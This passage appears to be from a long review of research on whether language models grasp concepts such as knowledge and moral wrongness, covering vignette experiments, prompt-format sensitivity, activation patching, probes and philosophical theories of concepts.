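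The method only partly worked. In the main experiment, the standard deviation of answers averaged 1.16 for people, about 0.7 for Gemini Pro and Llama, and a little under 0.6 for Claude and GPT-4o. The temperature of 0.4 chosen for Claude is also puzzling. Claude's answers varied only about half as much as people's, so a higher temperature should have been a better match if it increased the variation. Either temperature had little effect on how much Claude's answers varied, or ten runs were too few to measure the effect.

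Calibration does remove one excuse, however, since it shows that a badly chosen temperature is not the whole reason for the models' uniformity.

### Telling a model to hurry

In the time-pressure experiments, unlike the usual tests, a model might show that it grasps the concept by answering differently from people. In an earlier study of people, participants who had to answer within four seconds relied more on a rule's purpose and less on its text than those who had to wait 15 seconds. Breaking the text raised the share of "broke the rule" answers by 48 percentage points under time pressure and by 66 after a delay. Violating the purpose raised it by 39 points under time pressure and by 24 after a delay.

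The researchers added a reminder to each story that the participant had only four seconds to answer or had to reflect for 15. The reminder can't change how much time a model has, because the model answers with a single number in both cases. A model that repeats the published human results should therefore change its answers in response to the reminder, while one that only applies the concept should not.

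| Respondent | Effect of the 15-second reminder, compared with the four-second one |
|---|---|
| People (with real time limits) | More weight on text, less on purpose |
| GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B | No detectable change |
| Gemini Pro | Breaking only the text counts as a violation more often (70% against 54%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | The same for text (98% against 89%), but also for purpose (24% against 18%), unlike people |
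| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash | Same direction as people |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 | More weight on purpose, unlike people |

The smaller, newer models were all sensitive to the reminder, which the researchers had not expected. They acknowledge that the two models that followed the human pattern raise a concern about memorisation. But the reminder's effects often disappeared when the system message or the scale changed, while the effects of text and purpose never did.

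However, a model that follows the human pattern has not necessarily memorised the published result. Some of the system messages told the model that it was a participant in a psychological study. A model that answers as a participant might infer, without having seen the result, that a hurried person would answer differently. It is also unclear why a model ignores the reminder, since it might recognise that the reminder is irrelevant or fail to process it. The experiment shows that models differ, but it is a poor test of what they have memorised.

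### Giving a model more room to reason

Developers can adjust how much some models reason before they answer, and increasing it is closer to giving a person more time. The last experiment set reasoning to low, medium and high for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and the open model GPT-OSS 120B, with 60 runs at each level.

The effort setting made no detectable difference in three of the five models. GPT-OSS was more likely to find a violation at low effort. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the rule's text fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high effort. More reasoning therefore reduced the text's influence on the model's judgments, whereas a delay increases its influence on people's. The rule's text and purpose both affected judgments at every effort level in all five models.

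Nunes and colleagues conclude that models, like competent speakers, mostly apply the concept of a rule fluently, without needing to work it out. They may be right, but the effort setting may also have had less effect than its name suggests. In a small follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 returned written reasoning for only three of 24 answers at high effort. Much of the reasoning the researchers obtained was about the text of the rule, even in stories like the one about the parrot, where the visitor violates the rule's purpose but not its text.

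### A new crash

People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. In the third experiment of *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested blame with a new story that language models could not have seen. A supermarket's vehicle goes out of control and kills a pedestrian after swerving to avoid a car that suddenly changed lanes. A person drives the vehicle in one condition, and it is fully automated in the other. In November 2023, the researchers gave the story to 259 people in China, and to GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 234 chats each.

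| Respondent | Blame for the human driver (1–10) | Blame for the machine | Difference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

Both models gave the machine higher blame ratings, as people did. GPT-4's effect size was five times the human one, partly because the difference between its ratings was twice as large. The rest came from its answers varying less. GPT-3.5's difference was smaller than people's.

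GPT-3.5 had shown no such bias in an earlier experiment with a published crash story, which is the wrong way round for a model that relied on memorised results. (That experiment was in Chinese, though, and the one with the new story was in English for the models.)

The result may have less to do with machines than the title suggests. The question in the automated condition was about the blame due to "the automated driving system and its manufacturer", and the human condition had no counterpart to the manufacturer. When Chu and colleagues asked about the driverless car alone in another experiment, the models tended to rate it as *less* responsible than a human driver, often because its developers should share the responsibility. That reason for a lower rating would not apply to the new crash story, because its question already included the developers.

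The agreement was also limited to blame and causal responsibility. GPT-4 reported stronger negative feelings about the machine's crash, while people reported no difference. The researchers doubt that GPT-4's answers came from feelings, and they note that people and models can show the same pattern for different reasons. Testing with a new story can rule out memorised answers to that story without showing that the model reached its answer as a person would.

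### Case 1, Case 2, (A) and (B)

Oh and Demberg made changes that should not affect any of a model's answers. They started from Takemoto's version of the Moral Machine, in which a model chooses between two outcomes labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". They first found that the study had generated its dilemmas unevenly, with the outcome that spared more people appearing as Case 1 about three-quarters of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have appeared to prefer saving more lives. It would also have appeared to prefer pets to humans and the old to the young, because those outcomes were usually Case 1 too.

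They generated 50,000 balanced dilemmas and put them to open models in 16 formats. Some formats swapped the order of the outcomes or their labels, replaced the labels with "(A)" and "(B)", or used a different symbol to separate parts of the prompt. One turned the final instruction into a question, and another added an instruction never to start the response with "I", to prevent refusals. The table shows how often valid answers differed from those given in the original format.

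| Model | Changed, with "Case" labels | Changed, with letter labels | Same answer in all 16 formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48% | 58% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 41% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16% | 25% | 12.6% |

Answering at random would change 50% of the answers, so Llama 2 7B was hardly responding to the dilemmas. When the options had letter labels and it gave a valid answer, it nearly always chose "(B)". Takemoto's finding that Llama 2 differed from people about whom to save was therefore largely an effect of the labels. Oh and Demberg conclude more broadly that models cannot reason morally about these dilemmas and that earlier claims about their moral judgments in them do not hold up.

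That goes too far for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, because giving the same answer in all 16 formats is a very demanding standard. If each of the other 15 formats independently changed a fifth of the answers, only 3.5% would stay the same throughout, whereas 12.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's did. Some changes are also due to chance, since at the temperature the researchers used (0.6), a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. The dilemmas vary in up to nine respects at once, and many must be close calls. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets, where people's preferences are clearest. When one option killed people and the other spared them, the models chose accurately across the formats.

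A model's answer might change easily because the dilemma is a close call, but the bracketed letter labelling an option is still not a reason to run somebody over. Researchers who use only one format can't tell whether a model's answer depends on the victims or on the label.

### The models, the items or the measure

In Schröder and colleagues' tests, the models' answers barely changed when the scenarios' meaning changed, while in Nunes and colleagues' tests they changed much as people's did. Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers scored agreement. Measured by correlation, agreement looked very strong on the original 30 scenarios and very weak on the reworded ones, although GPT-4o-mini's answers hardly changed. Grizzard and colleagues' almost perfect correlation was similarly misleading, since Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment*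 (2026) reports clear gaps between ChatGPT's ratings and people's in 52 of the study's 60 situations.

The measure exaggerates the conflict between the two sets of results, but they still conflict when both are scored by how many points a change in the story moves the ratings. In the 30 scenarios, the models' ratings moved between a fifth and just over half as far as people's. In the rule stories, breaking the rule's text moved the models' ratings about as far as people's, or further.

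Differences between the models are a more plausible cause, though they can't easily explain all of it. The two tests had no models in common, but some were closely related. GPT-4o-mini is a smaller sibling of GPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 70B comes from almost the same generation as Llama 3.2 90B. Nunes and colleagues also got their results from small, cheap models. Newer and larger models do seem less affected by some changes. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that adding negative emotions to a story moved Llama 3.1 8B's rating by at least three points on a seven-point scale in over 20% of cases, whereas ratings from GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely moved by more than a little. But this is evidence that a model's judgments can resist a change, which is different from the ability to detect one that the 30 scenarios test.

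The items themselves probably explain the most. A rule story states a rule and its purpose, then describes a visitor who plainly does or doesn't fit each of them, so the model has all the information it needs. In the reworded scenarios, a single unexpected word appears in a sentence that otherwise reads like a familiar misdeed or kindness, and nothing else in the sentence draws attention to it. The dilemmas that Sauter and Schirmer altered are more like the rule stories because whole phrases spelled out the new circumstances, and the models' verdicts on them shifted about as much as people's.

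If this is right, the models can use a feature that a story makes explicit but may miss it when the surrounding words suggest the opposite. Researchers could test this by crossing the two designs, hiding the decisive word in a rule story (for example, by changing "guide dog" to "guard dog") and adding a sentence to the prisoner scenario saying that the prisoners were guilty. They would also need to ask for more than a verdict. Wu and Dreher found that their models, like people, rated a doctor who reported fraud more favorably than one who kept quiet. But every model also rated the doctor who spoke up as more motivated to help others, by 0.65 to 3.52 points, while people's ratings of that motive did not change.

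## Evidence from inside models and from fine-tuning

If a model answers that Priya doesn't know the kiln is on, that answer alone doesn't show whether the model detected the luck in her case or only the mention of a faulty lamp. Researchers with access to the model's internals can test more directly whether it computes the feature that people respond to, and whether that feature causes its answer.

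To study a model's internal workings, researchers need an open model, meaning one whose developers publish the numbers that make it up. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, about 30 in a small model. At each token, every layer receives a long list of numbers, called activations, adjusts it and passes it up. The list that leaves the top layer at the last token determines what the model writes next. Researchers can read these lists, alter them, or replace them with lists from another run.

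### The Knobe effect before and after fine-tuning

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bianca Raimondi, Daniela Dalbagno and Maurizio Gabbrielli looked for the Knobe effect inside open models. They used 80 short scenarios built like the chairman case, 40 with a harmful side effect and 40 with a helpful one. In one harmful scenario, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill caused the deaths intentionally. The base and fine-tuned versions of each model rated every scenario 283 times, at temperatures between 0.85 and 1.15.

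| Model | Base: harm | Base: help | Base: gap | Fine-tuned: harm | Fine-tuned: help | Fine-tuned: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 | 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 | 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
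| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 | 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |

In an earlier study, people's ratings averaged 7.62 for harm and 4.47 for help, a gap of 3.15 points. This gap is a rough basis for comparison, since it comes from 22 people who rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

Fine-tuning widened the gap in all six models, but not always to the size found in people. The gap is about half as large as people's in the Llama and Mistral models, and nearly twice as large in the largest Gemma model. Fine-tuning also raised the ratings for helpful side effects in most of the models, to above 6 in three of them. Those three became more likely to call any side effect intentional, especially a harmful one, whereas people are fairly reluctant to call helpful side effects intentional.

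### Copying activations from one version into the other

To find out where the effect arises, Raimondi and colleagues first compared the average activations for harmful and helpful scenarios, layer by layer, at the last token of the prompt. The averages hardly differed in the base versions, but in the fine-tuned versions they differed strongly in the middle and late layers. This comparison can't show what causes the ratings, because harmful and helpful scenarios contain different words, and the activations may differ for reasons unrelated to intention.

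So they intervened using activation patching, which works here because fine-tuning changes the weights in a model's layers but not the number or order of the layers.

1. Give the same scenario to the base version and the fine-tuned version.
2. Pick a layer and save the base version's activations there.
3. Put them in place of the fine-tuned version's activations at the same layer.
4. Let the remaining layers of the fine-tuned version carry on from there, and record the rating.
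5. Do this for all 80 scenarios and subtract the average rating for help from the average for harm.
6. Start again with the next layer.

Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap between the models' intentionality ratings for harm and help from 1.60 to 0.00 in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to 0.00 in Mistral 7B, and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning places the effect in a small set of middle and late layers.

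The experiment shows that the later fine-tuned layers can't produce the Knobe effect from the base version's activations, but it doesn't show that the effect is located in the patched layer. Copying the base version's activations into the fine-tuned Llama at layer 11 carries over everything the base version computed in its first 11 layers, so the patch removes the contribution of all the earlier fine-tuned layers at once.

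The patched models' scores on general tests fit this reading. On average, they lost at most 1.5 percentage points compared with the fine-tuned versions. But the patch also undid other effects of fine-tuning in Mistral. The model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell from 55.9% to 46.1%, about three-quarters of the way back to the base version's 42.6%.

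The paper also reports only the gaps after patching, not the ratings. A gap of zero could mean that the model now gives harm and help the same sensible rating, or that it answers 5 for every story.

Hybrids of base and fine-tuned models often lose much of what fine-tuning added. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, combined the early and late layers of base and fine-tuned models in all four possible ways, in five model families that included Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B. Fine-tuned late layers favoured the fine-tuned model's choice of next token more than base late layers did, by 2.44 points in the model's raw scores when the early layers were also fine-tuned, but by only 0.76 when the early layers came from the base model. However, the late layers of a model fine-tuned for mathematics worked just as well on the base model's activations as on its own.

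Copying activations in the other direction would also be useful. Loos and Eberle (*KV-Cache Patching*, 2026) fine-tuned three small models to show 12 behaviours, then copied stored activations between the base and fine-tuned versions in both directions. Activations from the fine-tuned version were usually enough to make the base version answer in German or refuse harmless requests, and activations from the base version mostly stopped the fine-tuned version from doing so. Skills such as extracting data into a fixed format mostly didn't transfer. Loos and Eberle suggest that when a behaviour does transfer, fine-tuning has activated something the base model could already express. If the Knobe effect transferred in this way, that would suggest that fine-tuning had activated an existing tendency rather than taught the model a new skill.

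### Where does the human pattern come from?

These results are puzzling because people show the Knobe effect and their writing presumably reflects it, so a model trained to predict that writing should show it too. If the effect appears mainly after fine-tuning, it may come partly from the people who write example answers for the model or rate its answers. Cheung and colleagues' comparison of Llama versions suggested that fine-tuning also contributes to the biases towards inaction and "no". Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, also found stronger cognitive biases in fine-tuned models.

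Raimondi and colleagues think the asymmetry comes from human text and is already latent in the base models. In their account, fine-tuning makes it appear by rewarding coherent judgments, whereas predicting text means imitating many writers, which doesn't require consistent verdicts.

A more mundane explanation is that base models are bad at answering questions on a scale. If the number a model writes after "Answer:" depends only weakly on the story, every difference between stories will shrink, including the Knobe effect. The base versions' averages all lie between 3.5 and 5.6, which is about what one would expect from such a model.

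Two studies provide good independent evidence of this weakness. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, had Gemma 4 12B rate people's motives from 1 to 6. The fine-tuned version rated a motive 2.3 to 2.7 points higher when a text stated it than when the text stated the opposite motive. The base version's ratings differed by only about half a point, even with four example ratings in its prompt, and the researchers called their planned comparison of the two versions "uninformative". Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, found that base models gave many more unusable answers to survey vignettes than fine-tuned models did, for instance by listing several options instead of choosing one.

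Several tests could tell a missing effect from a badly used scale:

- Add scenarios with obvious answers, such as a planned murder and a pure accident. A base model that rates these far apart but treats harmful and helpful side effects alike really does lack the effect. One that can't separate murder from accident can't tell us anything about side effects.
- Drop the scale and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Answered example questions in the prompt help with this. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that they concentrated models' predictions on those two words, so that base and fine-tuned versions could be compared.
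- Fine-tune a base model to use a 0–10 scale on morally neutral material, such as how heavy various objects are. If the Knobe effect then appears, the model must have learned it from text and lacked only a way to express it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, ran a related experiment on 32 cognitive biases, not including the Knobe effect. They fine-tuned two base models, each on its own usual data and on the other's. Models with the same base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same fine-tuning data, although neither group clustered tightly. Yet the base models scored close to zero on the three biases for which the paper lists their scores. An effect can therefore be almost invisible in a base model's answers and still depend more on the base model than on the fine-tuning data.

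Base models seem to learn moral distinctions from text. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 base and fine-tuned models and found that their activations distinguish moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty much as people do. It reports that this structure arises before fine-tuning, which then selectively changes it. This makes a latent Knobe effect more plausible, but a model can distinguish care from loyalty without moral considerations affecting its judgments about intention.

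### What a probe fails to prove

Much of this research relies on probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a feature from a model's activations, such as whether a character's belief is true by luck. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information. As *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out, it doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers. The probe may also have learned to detect something that only correlates with the feature, such as the word "fault".

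The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann make the same point about belief. They argue that an internal state that carries information counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour appropriate to its content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses their work.

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, reports that a probe on Qwen2.5-7B identified the correct moral verdict, acceptable or unacceptable, for every question in a benchmark test, while the model's own answers were correct only 61.3% of the time. The probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model encoded the correct verdict but often failed to use it, or the probe relied on wording that correlated with the verdicts in that dataset.

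Another of Shi's probes classified questions as being about a rule or about consequences. It was also perfect on the benchmark, but on 32 newly written items its accuracy was 59.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 75% for a simple list of keywords.

Researchers can go further by steering, which means adding a pattern found by a probe to the model's activations and checking whether the answers change. Shi's pattern for rules and consequences shifted verdicts more than twice as much as random patterns did. But removing the patterns at one layer had almost no selective effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them there. Comparing against random patterns matters because almost any large enough disturbance will change some answers. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) has no such comparison and therefore describes its steering results as preliminary.

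### Motives that a model reports but barely represents

Wu and Shi used both probes and steering to study the case of a doctor who reports a colleague for overbilling. Models give this doctor more credit for good motives, and less blame for bad ones, than people do. A fine-tuned model might have learned not to mention malice that it detects, or it might not detect any.

They trained one probe per motive on 70 everyday events, each written in four versions that differ only in the sentence explaining why the person acted. They then read the activations of the fine-tuned Gemma 4 12B just before it gave its rating, and put the reading and the rating on one scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when the doctor reports the fraud inside the clinic:

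| Motive | Internal reading | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |

For the two bad motives, the probe's reading and the model's rating don't differ significantly, so there is no sign that the ratings understate malice. For the two good motives, the ratings are much higher than the readings. Adding a sentence that gave the doctor a grudge raised both the reading and the rating for intent to harm, so the low reading for that motive isn't simply a failure of the probe.

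Steering the model towards intent to harm raised its rating for that motive to the human level. It also raised the rating for self-interest almost to the human level and pushed the rating for concern for others, which was already above the human level, even higher. The pattern therefore affects the ratings but is not specific to one motive. Wu and Shi also caution that a reading near zero rules out only the kind of signal their probe can detect, so the model might still represent malice in other ways.

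### Following a belief through the layers

The best causal evidence so far concerns belief. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 70B and two other fine-tuned models. In a story like theirs, Bob fills one container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes is in her container, the model answers "coffee". In a second story, Carla goes first and pours tea, so the answer is "tea".

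The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. When they copied them from a layer after layer 56, the answer changed to "tea", as expected if the activations already contained the answer. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. Their theory had predicted this because the activations at that stage hold a pointer to the drink that came first rather than the name of a drink, and the first drink in Bob and Carla's original story was beer.

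The intervention makes the model give a particular wrong answer that follows from one theory of how it works. Neither a probe nor the model's ordinary answers could have provided this evidence. However, the stories are very simple, and the researchers used only those that the model answered correctly. They also found that when a story specifies who can see whom, the model uses that information to update the beliefs it attributes to each character.

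None of this work tests the concept of knowledge, and studies of "knowledge" inside models are often about stored facts. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), for example, copied activations between base and fine-tuned models and found that fine-tuning preserves the original representations of facts and adds new ones. But the method that worked for Carla's coffee could work for Priya's kiln, if a researcher copied activations from the story in which an electrician has repaired the lamp into the one in which nobody has. If the model then answers that Priya knows the kiln is on, while its answers about whether the kiln is on and what she believes stay the same, the copied activations encode something close to the difference between knowing and being right by luck.

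## What agreement shows about grasp of a concept

Most people say that Paul, who has confused his wife with another patient called Mary Jones, doesn't know that his wife is in hospital. If a model gives the same answer, this is evidence that it grasps the concept of knowledge, but only to the extent that a model without the concept would have been likely to answer differently.

### How surprising is the agreement?

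Agreement with people about a famous story is weak evidence that a model grasps the concept, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a researcher starts from even odds that a model has the concept, and that a model with it has a 90% chance of agreeing with people about the story. A model without the concept could have picked up the usual verdict in training, so suppose its chance of agreeing is 85%. Among 100 models of each sort, 175 would agree with people, and 90 of those would have the concept. Agreement therefore raises the researcher's estimate only from 50% to about 51%.

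On a new story, a model without the concept might have only a 30% chance of agreeing. In that case, 120 models agree, and 90 of them (75%) have the concept.

| Chance that a model without the concept agrees | Probability of grasp if the model agrees | Probability of grasp if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 51% | 40% |
| 30% | 75% | 13% |

The last column is calculated from the models that disagree. With the famous story, 10 of these models have the concept and 15 lack it, while with the new story, 10 have it and 70 lack it. Disagreement on the new story is therefore also stronger evidence that a model lacks the concept.

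Agreement on each new story of this kind multiplies the odds by three. Agreement on five would raise the probability from 50% to over 99% if a model without the concept could agree only by chance, independently on each story. But if one shortcut produces agreement on all five, and 30% of models without the concept have that shortcut, the probability rises to at most 75%. This is a risk with closely matched stories, since a pattern learned from the monkey in the restaurant may also work for the parrot.

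The starting probability also matters. Someone who thinks a system trained on text has only a 1% chance of having the concept should raise that to about 3% after the same new story. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace much of the disagreement over what models can do to such background assumptions, which often go unstated.

Nobody can directly measure how likely agreement would be without grasp. The extreme case of agreement without grasp is a lookup table such as "Blockhead", the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which finds every reply in a gigantic database of conversations. Millière and Buckner deny that language models are like this, because the models write text that appears nowhere in their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. They take more seriously the possibility that models do well on cases close to their training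 examples and badly on cases further away. If so, the most informative stories are those least like anything published, provided people can still judge them.

Stories that divide people can also be useful. When Turri reran the story of the burglars' pen, 57% of participants said that Katie really knows there is a pen on the table. A competent speaker therefore has only about a 57% chance of giving the majority answer. But a model that just repeats the epistemology literature should answer that she doesn't know. If such a model has a 10% chance of answering that she does, then agreement with the majority raises the probability that a model has a competent speaker's grasp of the concept from 50% to 85%. Agreement on the other new story raises it only to 75%, even though people agree with each other much more about that story.

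### Concepts that agree so far

However many stories a model has judged, there are always more. If ten yes/no stories remain, there are 1,024 possible sets of answers to them, each of which fits the answers already given and is in effect a different concept.

Most of these continuations are silly, but some are not. The stories about Priya's kiln and the decoy about Wanda's repaired clock all mention a device that has gone wrong. A model that answers them correctly might have a concept of knowledge that excludes lucky true beliefs, or it might follow a narrower rule, that luck rules out knowledge only when a device is faulty. A story with no faulty device could separate the two. Suppose Priya believes the kiln is on because the studio's timetable says it is on every Tuesday. The studio has cancelled this week's firing, but a student who didn't hear has switched the kiln on, so Priya is right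 by luck. Under the broader concept she doesn't know that the kiln is on, but under the narrower rule she does. Some other rule will also fit whichever answer the model gives.

Teachers also test people with a handful of questions, and this usually works. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short exam can catch the mistake.

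Mancoridis and colleagues formally define an interpretation of a concept as a function that gives 1 for each example that falls under the concept on that interpretation and 0 for all others. Let *c* be the correct interpretation, and let *H* be the set of interpretations that people can have. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that anyone with an interpretation in *H* who answers them all correctly must have *c*. The same questions are a valid test for models if models can have only the interpretations in *H*. If models can have interpretations outside *H*, a model can pass the test with the wrong concept, which the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

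"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk-cost fallacy. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But even for those concepts, they misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the time when asked to write or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then classified the word as not rhyming.

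This is good evidence that a correct definition is a weaker sign of understanding in a model than in a person. It is weaker evidence that models lack the concepts, because a model can understand a task and still fail to carry it out. GPT-4o's last answer suggests that it could recognize rhymes but had trouble writing them. The study also had no human comparison group and relied on the researchers' judgment that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes.

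In another test, models produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and later had to identify which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini less than 2%. The two most consistent models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both reason before they answer, so some of the contradictions may have been careless errors that newer models avoid.

None of the 32 concepts was knowledge or moral wrongness, and a definition couldn't serve as the keystone for either because nobody has one that works. Experimenters design vignettes to catch mistakes that people might make, but the framework shows that testing a model also requires stories that would catch mistakes no person would make.

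One way to do this is to vary details that shouldn't matter. The philosopher Joshua May, who worked with Google DeepMind researchers and others on a roadmap for testing moral competence, gives an example in UAB Reporter (2026). Lying to your spouse may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, but it is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. No one would bother to test human participants for this. The roadmap recommends varying both relevant and irrelevant details in each question, and using cases that models haven't seen. One of its own cases, which involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother, is unlikely to have appeared in an ethics textbook.

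### Reporting a verdict and reaching one

Models may treat "knows" and "wrong" as labels for whatever other people call knowledge or wrongdoing, much as a tour guide can know which remarks the locals consider blasphemous without believing that anything is sacred. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera note that models' output is mostly backward-looking and reflects the spread of views in their training text. In ethics, the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from the reproduction of such patterns is called the facsimile problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists it among the main obstacles to measuring moral competence.

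Predicting people's verdicts is better evidence of grasping a concept than remembering them. A guide could memorise a list of forbidden remarks without having the concept of blasphemy. But to tell which new remarks will offend people, the guide must be picking up on whatever makes a remark blasphemous, which is most of what it takes to grasp the concept. The guide lacks only the commitment that goes with it, and would never criticise anyone for blaspheming. So if a model correctly predicts what people would say about new and varied stories, most of the evidence that it grasps the concept remains even if its answers are "mere reports" of what people would say.

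A model might sort stories about knowledge flawlessly but not apply the concept in its own decisions. Vignettes alone can't detect, for example, whether it ignores who knows what when it decides whose word to rely on.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between what people do and what is right. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compared what models judge to be right, what they predict people will do and what they themselves decide. The models favoured fairness when judging what was right, but predicted that people would favour those close to them. Their own decisions followed their judgments of rightness, so they were not answering every moral question by predicting human behaviour. However, people also write a great deal about what is right, and a model could be reporting that instead.

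A common reply is that people rely on others for their concepts too. We can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because we belong to a community in which the name has a history of use. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models' words may refer to things in much the same way, because the models learned from that community's writing.

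This reply works better for galaxies than for knowledge. We accept astronomers' corrections about Andromeda, but ordinary speakers don't defer to epistemologists in this way about "know", and the two groups give different verdicts on some Gettier cases. Someone who could never say whether an act was wrong without asking others would also seem to have a poor grasp of wrongness. People defer about some cases and judge others for themselves, so the reply shows that someone can defer and still have a concept, but not that deference is enough for having one.

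Researchers could measure how much a model is reporting other people's views by asking it three questions about each new story: whether the character knows, what most people would say, and what most philosophers would say. The informative stories are those where the last two answers should differ. If the model's own verdict always matches one group's, even after a change to a detail that matters only to that group, this would suggest that the model either is reporting that group's view or has learned its concept. If the verdict matches neither group's but changes sensibly with the details, reporting is a poor explanation.

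Another approach is to grade reasons as well as verdicts. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise evaluations for focusing on verdicts and neglecting the quality of the reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes related work that scores how well models identify and weigh the morally relevant features of a case, with ethicists as the baseline. Grading reasons catches models that reach the right verdict for an obviously bad reason. But a model can learn to recite reasons as well as verdicts, and most people are much better at recognising knowledge than at explaining why it is knowledge.

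### What it takes to have a concept

How much a verdict shows also depends on what having a concept involves, and philosophers have long disagreed about that. Three kinds of theory lead to different conclusions about models.

| Theory | What the concept of knowledge requires | What verdicts on stories show |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Connecting it correctly to other concepts, such as truth and belief | Some of the connections |
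| Causal contact | The right causal link to the thing itself, directly or through other speakers | Very little |
| Classification | Sorting cases correctly, including new ones | A good deal, if the cases are new and varied |

On the conceptual-role theory, a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. For example, knowing something, unlike believing it, implies that it is true. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that language models learn such roles from text. Many human concepts, such as justice and prime number, also have no direct connection to perception, and writing contains plenty of evidence about how they relate to one another. If they are right, questions about what follows from a claim to know something are as important as Gettier cases.

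Millière and Buckner list several problems with this theory. If the whole network fixes every meaning, changing any part of it could change them all, and no two speakers would share a concept. It is also unclear whether statistical connections between words amount to inferences. Finally, Block's version of the theory included links to sensory input and behaviour, which a text-only model doesn't have in any straightforward way. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) develops this last point, arguing that human conceptual roles themselves rest on bodily experience and social practices, so a model that copies their formal pattern captures little of the meaning.

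That objection is strongest for concepts like red or heavy. It is harder to say which experience a model would need in order to grasp the concept of knowledge. Perhaps it would need to have been certain of something and then found out that it was wrong. The objection is more plausible for moral wrongness, since someone who had never felt pain or resentment might well miss part of what people mean by it.

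Causal theories, which go back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, hold that a chain of speakers connects a word to the world, starting with whoever first applied it. A speaker can refer to a thing despite being ignorant or mistaken about it. One objection to extending this to models is that, on Kripke's account, each speaker must intend to use the word as the previous one did, and models may have no intentions. One reply that Millière and Buckner discuss is that a model's design substitutes for the intention, because developers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Another is that mechanical repetition is enough.

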